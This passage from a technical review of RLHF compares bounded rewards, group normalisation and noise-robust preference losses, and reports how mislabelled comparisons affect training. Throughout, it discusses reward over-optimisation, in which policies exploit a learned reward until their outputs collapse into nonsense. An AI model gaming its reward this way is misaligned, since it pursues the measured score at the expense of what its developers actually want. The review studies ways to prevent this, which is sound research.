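Random label flips make the probabilities wrong in a different way. When the reward is a directly measured win rate, a smaller β can cancel their effect. This works for PAR only if the reward model correctly predicts the recorded win rates against the reference. The reward model has usually not been trained on comparisons between the policy's response and the reference, so it has to infer the result from other comparisons.

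In an example with three responses, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C is the reference. With clean labels, PAR gives A a reward of 0.988 and B 0.900, a lead of 0.088. With 10% of labels flipped and every pair compared equally often, the learned rewards of A and B are 2.56 and 1.28 above C's. PAR turns these into 0.928 and 0.782, so A's lead grows to 0.146. If the reward were instead the win rate against C measured directly from the noisy labels, A's lead would shrink to 0.070.

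Heavier noise can also reduce the sigmoid's effect by shrinking the reward gaps. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that as the share of flipped labels rises, the reward model's probability for the better response concentrates around 0.5. A flip rate of 30% caps the gap for a well-measured pair at 0.85. The sigmoid is nearly straight between −0.85 and 0.85, so PAR then acts much like division by four. It still limits an extreme score on an unusual response, such as one whose only similar training example had the wrong label.

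*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) addresses the assumption by calibrating a language-model judge against labels, so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and using the calibrated probability as the reward. It also notes that miscalibration in a reward passes into the trained policy. But calibration can only be as good as the labels. If 10% of them flip at random, a perfectly calibrated judge will never give a probability above 90%.

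### One epoch, two epochs and the best checkpoint

Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. In the January 2026 version of their paper, the main dataset is about 33,000 filtered comparisons from UltraFeedback. The reward model matched about 70% of the labels on held-out pairs. They trained each policy with PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts). Every tenth of an epoch, they measured the policy's win rate against the starting policy, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

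The experiments compared PAR with the raw reward and seven other methods. Three of these change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, ODIN learns a separate score for length and discards it, and Reg penalises large scores while the reward model trains. The other four transform the reward model's output by standardising, clipping, min–max rescaling or taking the log-sigmoid. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, with the judge's verdicts corrected for response length. The starting policy scores 50% by definition.

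| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

After a full epoch, the policy trained on the raw reward had collapsed. When asked to outline a slide presentation on chip design in aerospace, it wrote nonsense about "captivating cosmic threads". The policies trained with PAR, min–max and WARM did not collapse. PAR led min–max by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction. Both figures are below the lead of at least 5 points over competing methods stated in the paper's abstract.

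The last column gives each method's score at the checkpoint that had the highest win rate on Fu and colleagues' own test prompts. These scores all lie between 69.0% and 72.2%, and PAR's is slightly below the raw reward's. PAR scored 1.4 points lower at this checkpoint than at the end of the epoch, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR does not raise peak performance. Its benefit is that developers can stop training at almost any point without ruining the policy.

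That benefit is real, because finding the peak requires repeatedly evaluating the policy with a judge it is not trained against. A developer who relied on the learned reward instead would see it rise while the policy got much worse. PAR adds little for a developer who already evaluates the policy often with a separate judge.

When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs for the three best methods, min–max and WARM deteriorated, while PAR kept the highest win rate. PAR also held up for one epoch on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but using none, which amounts to an uncentred sigmoid, gave much worse results. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' test of the log-sigmoid without centring, so two groups working with different models have found that a squashing function needs a reference for each prompt.

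### A bound or a slower climb?

In a separate two-epoch test, Fu and colleagues also reduced over-optimisation by replacing every learned reward above 5.0 with 5.0. Policies trained on raw, standardised, clipped or log-sigmoid rewards began to deteriorate when the learned reward reached a particular level, about 6 in the main experiment. With PAR and min–max, the learned reward stayed below that level. A fixed ceiling works if the designer knows where the reward model stops being reliable. PAR does not require that knowledge, but it slows optimisation without stopping it at that point, as the figures for a probability of 0.8 show.

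Raising the weight of the KL penalty, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, even without a bound on the reward, which makes the comparison between PAR and the raw reward hard to interpret. A sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so at the same β the KL penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the learned reward. PAR may have avoided the collapse partly because its policy changed in much the same way as under the raw reward, but more slowly. The similar scores at the best checkpoint fit this explanation. Separating the effect of the bound from that of the stronger penalty would require comparing PAR with a raw reward divided by four, or comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for the log-sigmoid.

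The clipped reward shows that not every bound is enough. Fu and colleagues clipped it to within one standard deviation of a running mean. As the policy's scores rose, the mean rose too, which raised the upper limit. The reward was therefore bounded at each moment but could still climb over the course of training.

The failure of the log-sigmoid is harder to explain. Far above the reference, it is almost exactly as steep as the plain sigmoid, with a slope of 0.047 against 0.045 for a lead of 3. But the log-sigmoid's reference was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, while PAR used ordinary samples, so the log-sigmoid began to flatten later. It is also about twice as steep as the sigmoid at the reference, and for very poor responses it is four times as steep as the sigmoid ever gets. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure, as could the log-sigmoid's lack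 of a lower bound.

The result conflicts only partly with the earlier findings. After one epoch, the log-sigmoid scored far better than the raw reward, and its best checkpoint had the highest score of all. It collapsed later than the raw reward, and the main runs used a KL weight of only 0.005, a much weaker restraint than many developers would choose. At that value, the ideal policy under PAR would still multiply the odds of producing a response with a 99.9% win probability over one with 99% by e^(0.009/0.005) ≈ 6. The bound therefore does little to restrain the policy that training would eventually reach. Fu and colleagues also expect over-optimisation if training continues long enough.

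No independent group appears to have repeated the whole comparison. The comparison also slightly favours PAR, because PAR maximises an estimated win rate against the starting policy and the evaluations measure a win rate against that policy.

### Group normalisation can undo the flattening

GRPO has no critic, and it standardises the rewards of the responses to each prompt. Linear transformations of the reward therefore have no effect, and in Fu and colleagues' runs the raw, standardised and min–max rewards gave similar training curves. PAR did slightly better late in training. The win rate dipped towards the end, but the learned reward fell with it, so none of the GRPO runs showed over-optimisation. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a critic. If they are right, much of PAR's benefit under PPO came from making the critic's task easier, and developers who use GRPO have less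 to gain from it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also restores much of the differences between rewards that the sigmoid shrinks. If five responses to one prompt have centred rewards of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the sigmoid maps them to values between 0.982 and 0.9997.

| Centred reward | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage, raw | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| GRPO advantage, after the sigmoid | −1.88 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

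The sigmoid still brings the top responses closer together and separates the worst one from the rest. But the updates are as large as before, even though the reward model gives all five a near-certain chance of winning. If a scoring error moved the top response from 8 to 4, its advantage would fall by about 2.4 with the raw reward and still by about 2.0 after the sigmoid.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does this while training a language model to judge pairs of responses. In 78% of the groups, all sampled verdicts were for the same response, so the rewards differed only by small calibration terms, and dividing would have amplified those differences.

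### Wrong labels and bounded rewards together

Testing whether a bounded reward protects against mislabelled comparisons would require varying the flip rate and the bound in the same study. No published experiment seems to do this.

Fu and colleagues instead reduced the noise in the UltraFeedback data by keeping only pairs in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. They also dropped long texts and those containing the word "confidence". They did not check scores in HH-RLHF, whose labels are probably noisier, but they did not vary the noise there either. Their results are therefore about exploiting a reward model that is wrong for several reasons, including limited data and unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the same problem by redesigning the reward model, so it does not isolate the effect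 of a bound.

Lee and colleagues added label errors through their Mistake teacher, which flips 10% of labels. They kept the tanh on the reward model throughout and instead varied the training target, replacing labels of 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95. This brought only marginal gains on a simulated walking task.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make the nearest comparison in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, SPO, uses no reward model. It keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent episodes from the policy, has a simulated teacher compare each new episode with all of them, and uses the balance of wins and losses as the reward, which lies between −1 and 1. On simulated robot tasks, they compared SPO with a learned reward model that they kept updating during training.

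With error-free labels, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When the teacher flipped labels at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A single flip changes an episode's reward in SPO by at most 2 divided by the queue's length, or 0.2 for a queue of ten. But with a 20% flip rate, the flips in ten comparisons still give the reward a standard deviation of about 0.25, and SPO has no way to average them out beyond the queue. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so errors on similar episodes partly cancel.

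Swamy and colleagues offer the same explanation. Their result shows that a bounded reward can be less robust to random flips than a learned one, but it does not isolate the effect of the bound, because both rewards in the comparison were probably bounded. Their reward network follows the design of Lee and colleagues, which ends in a tanh.

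## Can the loss used to learn the reward limit the effect of a wrong label?

Some losses give almost no weight to a label that contradicts what the reward model has learned from other comparisons. This limits the effect of a wrong label if most similar comparisons are labeled correctly. It does not help when the wrong label is the only evidence about a pair, and it also reduces the effect of correct labels that the model predicts badly.

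### The weight of a contradicted label

In training, each comparison pushes its own reward gap g upwards. The strength of this push is the label's weight, w = −dℓ/dg, which is the downward slope of the loss. For cross-entropy, w = σ(−g). The table compares the weight across four losses. At g = −6, the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.25%.

| Loss | Weight | g = 2 | g = 0 | g = −2 | g = −6 |
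|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | σ(−g) | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Label smoothing, target 0.95 | 0.95 − σ(g) | 0.069 | 0.450 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| 10% random answers | 0.9σ(g)σ(−g) / (0.05 + 0.9σ(g)) | 0.112 | 0.450 | 0.601 | 0.043 |
| Sigmoid loss | σ(g)σ(−g) | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

The formulas for the last three losses follow from two derivatives: log σ(g) has slope σ(−g), and σ(g) has slope σ(g)σ(−g).

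- Label smoothing treats the recorded label as only 95% certain. Its loss is −0.95 log σ(g) − 0.05 log σ(−g), which gives a weight of 0.95σ(−g) − 0.05σ(g) = 0.95 − σ(g).
- If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, the predicted probability of the label is 0.05 + 0.9σ(g). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the weight is the slope of the probability divided by the probability itself.
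- The sigmoid loss is σ(−g), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Its weight is σ(g)σ(−g).

A higher learning rate can make up for a loss whose weights are all small, so the ratios between the weights in a row matter more than their sizes. Cross-entropy gives the contradicted label at g = −6 twice the weight of an undecided one at g = 0, while the sigmoid loss gives it one hundredth of the undecided label's weight.

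No convex loss can give a contradicted label less weight than an undecided one. The slope of a convex function never decreases as g rises, so the weight never increases. A redescending loss, whose weight falls to zero for strongly contradicted labels, must therefore be non-convex, and training with it can reach different solutions depending on where it starts.

The same losses can train a policy directly through DPO. If A is the response labelled better and B the other, the gap becomes

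g = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every gap is zero and every label has the same weight. A wrong label loses weight only if training on similar comparisons pushes its gap below zero. If no other comparison affects the pair, training fits the gap to the wrong label, which then looks correct.

### Smoothing the label or smoothing the prediction

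Researchers often confuse label smoothing with the random-answer model, because 10% random answers and a 0.95 target both involve a 5% error rate. In the appendix to B-Pref, Lee and colleagues say they follow Christiano and colleagues in using soft labels of 0.95 and 0.05, but Christiano and colleagues describe changing the predicted probability, not the label. The small gains from smoothing in B-Pref are therefore weak evidence about the random-answer model.

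Christiano and colleagues chose that model because people make some mistakes even when the comparison is obvious. The model's 5% error rate is at the low end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed among their annotators.

The random-answer model mixes the two possible labels inside the logarithm, while smoothing mixes them outside it. Chowdhury and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the smoothed loss is always at least as large as the random-answer loss. At g = 0, both losses equal 0.69 and both weights equal 0.45, so the methods behave alike early in training. At g = −6, the smoothed loss is 5.70 and the random-answer loss is 2.95.

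Label smoothing and the random-answer model also respond to flipped labels in opposite ways. Cross-entropy for the opposite label equals cross-entropy for the recorded label plus the gap g, since log(1 + e^g) = log(1 + e^(−g)) + g. Smoothing with an error rate of η therefore adds ηg to the loss, and so, on average, does flipping a share η of the labels. The flips already shrink the learned gap, and smoothing shrinks it again. With a true gap of 2, a 10% flip rate and unlimited labels, cross-entropy learns a gap of 1.42, and smoothing with a target of 0.9 learns 1.07. The random-answer model learns the true gap of 2 if the designer sets its flip rate to 10%.

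Smoothing does have one advantage when a pair has only one label. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 19 ≈ 2.94, even if the label is wrong, whereas the random-answer loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When a pair is labelled many times, the random-answer model can also be very sensitive to a single label. With an assumed flip rate of 5%, the fitted gap is infinite for 95 wins out of 100 but 4.5 for 94.

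### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K for some constant K. The sigmoid loss is an example, with K = 1. If each label flips with probability η, the expected loss on a comparison is

(1 − η)ℓ(g) + ηℓ(−g) = (1 − η)ℓ(g) + η(K − ℓ(g)) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(g) + ηK.

As long as η is below one half, flips only scale down the loss and add a constant, so the same reward model minimises it with or without them. The designer doesn't need to know η. Cross-entropy lacks this property because flips add the extra term ηg to the loss.

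Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply symmetric losses to DPO and call the method SymPO. They prove that, with unlimited data, minimising a symmetric loss ranks all responses correctly if people choose the response with the higher true reward more than half the time and every pair of responses can appear in the data. With a correct ranking, the KL-penalised policy earns a higher average true reward than the starting policy, because its closed form favours better responses, but it isn't necessarily the best possible policy.

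The ranking guarantee does not depend on how often annotators compare each pair, as long as they sometimes do. In the earlier example with four responses, flipped labels led cross-entropy to rank B above A because annotators had never compared the two. A small share of direct comparisons would not have corrected cross-entropy's ranking, but it would be enough for a symmetric loss to rank the two correctly, given enough labels. Without direct comparisons, the symmetric loss does not determine the order of A and B.

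Nishimori and colleagues also allow the error rate to depend on whether the first or second answer is truly better. Randomly swapping the two positions replaces these rates with a single average. This works for a bias towards whichever answer appears first, if the positions are random. The paper also gives the example of annotators who favour GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, which is harder to correct. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, and annotators reverse 40% of the choices against it and none of the choices for it. GPT-4's answer then wins 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64% of recorded comparisons. Swapping positions does not correct this false majority, even though both error rates are below one half.

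Because the sigmoid loss is symmetric, it doesn't preserve the reward's scale. If people prefer A with probability P, the expected loss is P − (2P − 1)σ(g), which keeps falling as the reward gap g grows whenever P is above one half. The best gap is therefore infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%. For repeated labels on one pair, minimizing the loss amounts to taking a majority vote. If A wins 51 of 101 comparisons, flipping one of A's wins changes the best gap from plus infinity to minus infinity, while under cross-entropy the best gap changes only from 0.02 to −0.02.

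Symmetric losses also have to be non-convex to be useful. A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(g) = K − ℓ(−g). If ℓ is convex, the right side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. An example is the "unhinged" loss 1 − g, which gives every comparison the same weight and has no minimum.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps some of the scale by mixing the sigmoid loss with cross-entropy, usually at 14 to 1. At g = −6, the mixture's weight is about a quarter of its peak, so the mixture reduces the effect of a contradicted label without removing it.

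### What symmetric losses achieved

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits. They drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then flipped some at random. The table shows how often each model scored the larger digit higher on new pairs. The ramp loss is a straight line between g = −1 and g = 1 and flat elsewhere.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
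|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

The symmetry proof can't fully explain these results, because cross-entropy would also rank the digits correctly with unlimited, balanced comparisons. The networks trained for 100 passes through a small dataset, so the cross-entropy model probably memorised flipped labels. The unhinged loss is symmetric too, but it did much worse than the sigmoid and ramp losses, which give little or no weight to contradicted labels. Reducing the weight of these labels seems to matter at least as much as symmetry.

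The language-model tests used Llama-3.2 3B, trained with DPO and several alternative losses on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. The table shows win rates against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
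| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Corrected for the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid and cross-entropy mixed | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points on one dataset and 5.2 on the other. About half of that lead was there without added flips. Errors in the original labels may explain that half, but the sigmoid loss also changes how far the policy moves at the same β and learning rate, which could explain it too. The ten random seeds varied only the generated responses, so the results don't include variation between training runs.

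Liang and colleagues tested their mixed loss on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback. With 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels deliberately flipped, its win rates were 89.2%, 87.6% and 86.3%, compared with 90.6%, 86.2% and 82.7% for DPO. DPO's 90.6% comes from an existing published model, so its 1.4-point lead without added flips is uncertain. Their full method also discards the comparisons with the highest loss and generates replacements, which raised the win rates to 91.1%, 88.6% and 87.7%.

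### Correcting for a known flip rate

The corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, called rDPO, is

[(1 − η)ℓ(g) − ηℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2η),

where ℓ is cross-entropy. Averaged over whether the label flips, the coefficient of the clean loss ℓ(g) is ((1 − η)² − η²)/(1 − 2η) = 1, and the terms in ℓ(−g) cancel. Because ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, the corrected loss also equals ℓ(g) − ηg/(1 − 2η).

In the second form, a label's weight is σ(−g) + η/(1 − 2η), which at η = 0.1 and g = −6 is 1.12, more than under ordinary cross-entropy. The correction adds the same amount to every label's weight, whether or not the label is correct, and relies on there being enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. This works when many comparisons determine the same gap. On a pair with a single label, the weight at η = 0.1 never drops below 0.125, so the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, even if the label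 is wrong.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO withstood flips better than DPO and label smoothing on film-review and dialogue data, but Nishimori and colleagues found that it did no better than DPO even when given the true flip rate. When Liang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on summaries with 40% added flips, rDPO scored 46.0% and DPO 35.2%. On UltraFeedback, rDPO beat DPO by only 1.9 points at that flip rate and trailed it by 2.7 points without added flips.

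### Why a squared loss has unbounded influence

IPO (Gheshlaghi Azar et al.) replaces cross-entropy with the squared loss (g − c)², which pulls the gap g towards a fixed target c. The weight is then 2(c − g). With c = 1, it is 14 at g = −6 and 122 at g = −60, whereas under cross-entropy it never exceeds 1. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped label under IPO has no upper limit.

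This is consistent with the earlier result that flipping one of n labels on a pair changes IPO's log odds by only 1/(βn), which applies when each pair has its own separate gap. In that case, the squared loss keeps the gap between −c and c, so the weight never exceeds 4c. In a network, training on other comparisons can move the gap far outside this range. For example, if a reward model has learned to give longer answers higher rewards, a pair with ten times the usual difference in length may have ten times the usual gap. A wrong label on such a pair then has a much larger effect on the shared parameters than an ordinary label.

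The squared loss also has a negative weight above the target, so it shrinks gaps that agree with the label but are too large. This keeps gaps finite, which may partly explain why IPO does not always do worse than DPO on noisy data. On summaries with 40% added label flips, Liang and colleagues found that IPO beat DPO 51.6% to 35.2% with Llama-2-7B but lost 45.2% to 49.6% with Mistral-7B.

### Capping the weight of every label

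Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own offset δ, which can explain a surprising label without changing the reward. Their method, R³M, minimises

−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|

for each comparison, with λ between 0 and 1. For a fixed gap, the best offset is

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0}.

When the offset is positive, g + δ equals log((1 − λ)/λ), and the label's weight is σ(−(g + δ)) = λ. When the offset is zero, the weight is the usual σ(−g), which is then at most λ. The method is therefore equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with the weight capped at λ, giving min{σ(−g), λ}. The offsets are not needed for training, but a positive offset is a useful sign that the label may be wrong.

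The resulting loss follows cross-entropy at high values of g and continues linearly at low ones. It is convex, so it cannot give a contradicted label less weight than an undecided one. With λ = 0.5, both have a weight of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, every label with a gap below log 9 ≈ 2.20 has a weight of 0.1. The method then behaves like the unhinged loss at the start of training.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can learn rewards as accurately as training on clean data if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which excludes a constant flip rate. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value every offset is zero, because no cross-entropy weight reaches 1. The guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary cross-entropy with bounded rewards, so it doesn't explain why capping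 would help.

The evidence for the cap is experimental. In one test on simulated robots, a teacher mislabelled the most obvious pairs in each batch. The table shows the trained policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The percentages for the two higher noise levels are calculated from the batch size implied by the first.

| Robot | Loss | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
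|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cross-entropy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The gains are modest compared with the variation across ten runs, and neither method was robust to the highest noise level. Bukharin and colleagues also chose the settings using the true return, which a designer who has to learn the reward would not know.

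When no labels were deliberately flipped, R³M raised DPO's win rate with Llama-2-7B from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons had positive offsets. Claude 3 agreed with the recorded labels less often on those comparisons, so the offsets picked out doubtful labels.

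### Hölder-DPO and the detection of wrong labels

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, label smoothing, rDPO and a distributionally robust variant of DPO are not redescending. In their abstract they claim this for all existing alignment methods, but they prove it only for those five. The sigmoid loss does redescend. So does the random-answer loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, because its weight is close to 18σ(g) when g is very negative, and this falls to zero as g decreases.

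Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the logarithm in cross-entropy with a power. The slope of −σ(g)^γ/γ has size

σ(g)^γ · σ(−g),

which is the cross-entropy weight multiplied by an extra factor σ(g)^γ. Here γ is a setting that the designer chooses. At γ = 0 the factor disappears and the weight is that of DPO, while at γ = 1 it is that of the sigmoid loss. With the default γ = 2, the weight is 0.125 at g = 0 and 0.000006 at g = −6. The full loss has a second term, which allows the method to estimate how many labels are wrong.

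The estimate relies on the *tail assumption* that, near the correct solution, the average of σ(g)^γ over the flipped labels is almost zero. This means a good model must assign a very low probability to nearly every flipped label, which is reasonable for obvious comparisons but not for close ones. With γ = 2, a flipped label on a pair with a true gap of 4 contributes 0.0003 to that average, but one on a pair with a true gap of 0.5 contributes 0.14.

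If the assumption holds, the flipped labels barely affect the fit, and the data look like a clean dataset scaled down to the share of correct labels. The method estimates that share as

mean(σ(g)^γ) · mean(σ(g)) / mean(σ(g)^(1+γ)).

Suppose the model gives 80% of the recorded labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0. All three means are then 0.8, so the estimated share of wrong labels is 20%. The method ranks the comparisons by σ(g) and flags the lowest 20%.

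Correct labels on close comparisons can raise the estimated share of wrong labels. If every label is correct, but the model gives half of them a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the formula with γ = 2 gives an estimate of 7% wrong.

The main experiments suited the assumption. In a task where GPT2-large writes positive continuations of film reviews, Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs whose true scores were within 0.1 of each other, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped and the default γ, it estimated a flip rate of 24%, and 93% of the comparisons it flagged were mislabelled, so it found a little over half of the flips. With γ = 6, the estimate rose to 41%, and 83% of the flagged comparisons were mislabelled. The estimated noise rate thus depends on γ, which the designer can't tune without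 knowing the true rate.

The method also had the highest win rates on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. Its win rate was 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64.7% with a 12-billion-parameter one, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the detector to HH-RLHF without flipping any labels, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In many of the flagged comparisons, the user had made a harmful request and both responses provided information. Such pairs may have no right answer, so the 25% may not all be reversed labels. Removing the flagged comparisons still improved every method they tested, and DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

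### A separate flip rate for each comparison

A method from December 2025 estimates which comparisons annotators are likely to get wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)],

where ε is the flip probability for that particular comparison. If ε is the same for all comparisons, this is the random-answer model. Here, a small logistic model predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and their learned rewards.

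The label's weight is

σ(−g) · (1 − 2ε)σ(g) / ((1 − 2ε)σ(g) + ε).

This weight equals the DPO weight at ε = 0 and is zero at ε = 0.5. Above 0.5 it is negative, so training pushes the gap against the label. A symmetric loss can't reverse labels, because it follows the majority label even where most labels are wrong.

But the labels alone can't show which interpretation is right. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing the reward gap leaves the loss unchanged, so "this preference is genuine" and "annotators usually get this wrong" can fit the labels equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that the method learns the same rewards as it would from clean data if the flip probabilities are right, and that it learns the flip probabilities quickly if the rewards are right. In practice, it has to estimate both. It fits the flip model in a warm-up phase, then alternates between training the rewards and the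 flip model. At a 20% flip rate, accuracy on held-out pairs was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

The gains over DPO were large. With 40% of labels flipped, Pythia-1B ranked 70.8% of clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% under DPO. On HH_Golden, a dataset with much clearer preferences, it ranked 98.8% correctly, compared with 58.6% under DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

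The test favoured this method because the flips followed the kind of pattern it was designed to find. Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model of the same features, flipping a label whenever the model's output exceeded 0.8. As a partial check, they allowed the flip model to use only response length during training. Real annotators' mistakes may depend on things that none of these features measure, such as whether an answer contains a subtle factual error.

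### Correct labels that look wrong

A redescending loss depends only on the gap, so it treats a correct label at g = −6 the same as a wrong one. Suppose a reward model has learned to score detailed medical answers above short ones, but an expert prefers a short answer because the detailed one recommends a dangerous dose. If g = −6 for this pair, the sigmoid loss needs about 100 such labels to match the gradient from one label at g = 0. Under cross-entropy, a single such label gives about twice the gradient of a label at g = 0.

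More labels on the same pair eventually correct the model, but more slowly under the random-answer and sigmoid losses than under cross-entropy. If 90% of experts prefer the short answer and the reward gap starts at −6, in favour of the other answer, the average push towards the right order is 0.898 under cross-entropy, 0.038 under the random-answer loss and 0.002 under the sigmoid loss. At the same learning rate, the gap initially moves about 450 times more slowly under the sigmoid loss than under cross-entropy.

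Rare cases are the most likely to lose influence. In DPO all labels start with equal weight, so common patterns shape the gaps first, and the exceptions lose weight before the model has learned to recognise them. Liang and colleagues keep some cross-entropy in their loss partly because its softer preferences may avoid discrimination against minorities. Filtering is worse for rare cases, because a removed comparison can't correct the model at all.

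## How much do wrong preference labels hurt in experiments?

In most experiments with standard training, flipping 10% of the labels does little damage, while flipping 40% does a lot. But on some tasks, flipping 10% badly hurts performance, and in one study an error rate of about 25% either ruined training or made almost no difference, depending on which comparisons were mislabeled.

### Atari games and simulated robots

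Contractors in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clip pairs. To measure the effect of such mistakes, the researchers repeated the training with a simulated annotator that normally follows the game's score, and made it err at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' had little effect in most of the nine games, but they seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores.

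Rare scoring is probably part of the reason. When neither clip contains any points, the annotator calls the pair a tie. Suppose only 5% of the 6,800 labels compare clips with different scores. That leaves 340 informative labels, and if mistakes can also turn a tie into a preference, a 10% error rate adds about 650 false preferences between tied clips. Rewards are just as rare in Private Eye, which did not stand out in the same way. But learning from comparisons had already made the agent there worse than one that only imitated a human player, so label errors could not lower its performance much further.

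Training with the contractors' own labels also failed in Montezuma's Revenge, but labelling mistakes explain only part of the failure. The contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

The mild results in the other games come from a reward model with several safeguards. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which reduces the weight of strongly contradicted labels. They also added noise to the input images, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and penalised large weights and large rewards. Wrong labels might have done more harm to an ordinary cross-entropy reward model.

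The results in B-Pref were less reassuring. Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but they often did poorly with Mistake, which flips 10% of labels, and with Stoc, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

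The trouble with Stoc is surprising because its errors would do no harm with unlimited labels. But the walking tasks used at most 2,000 labels, and the algorithms chose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. In a separate test with the Equal teacher, choosing pairs by uncertainty led to more ties than choosing them at random. Stoc's labels are closest to random for near-ties, so choosing pairs by uncertainty probably raises the error rate.

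Even correct labels on near-ties can be unhelpful. On the four-legged robot, the Equal teacher, which labels close pairs as equally good, led to better results than the Oracle teacher, which always picks the truly better option. A forced choice pushes the learned gap up, however small the true difference is.

### A few hundred human comparisons

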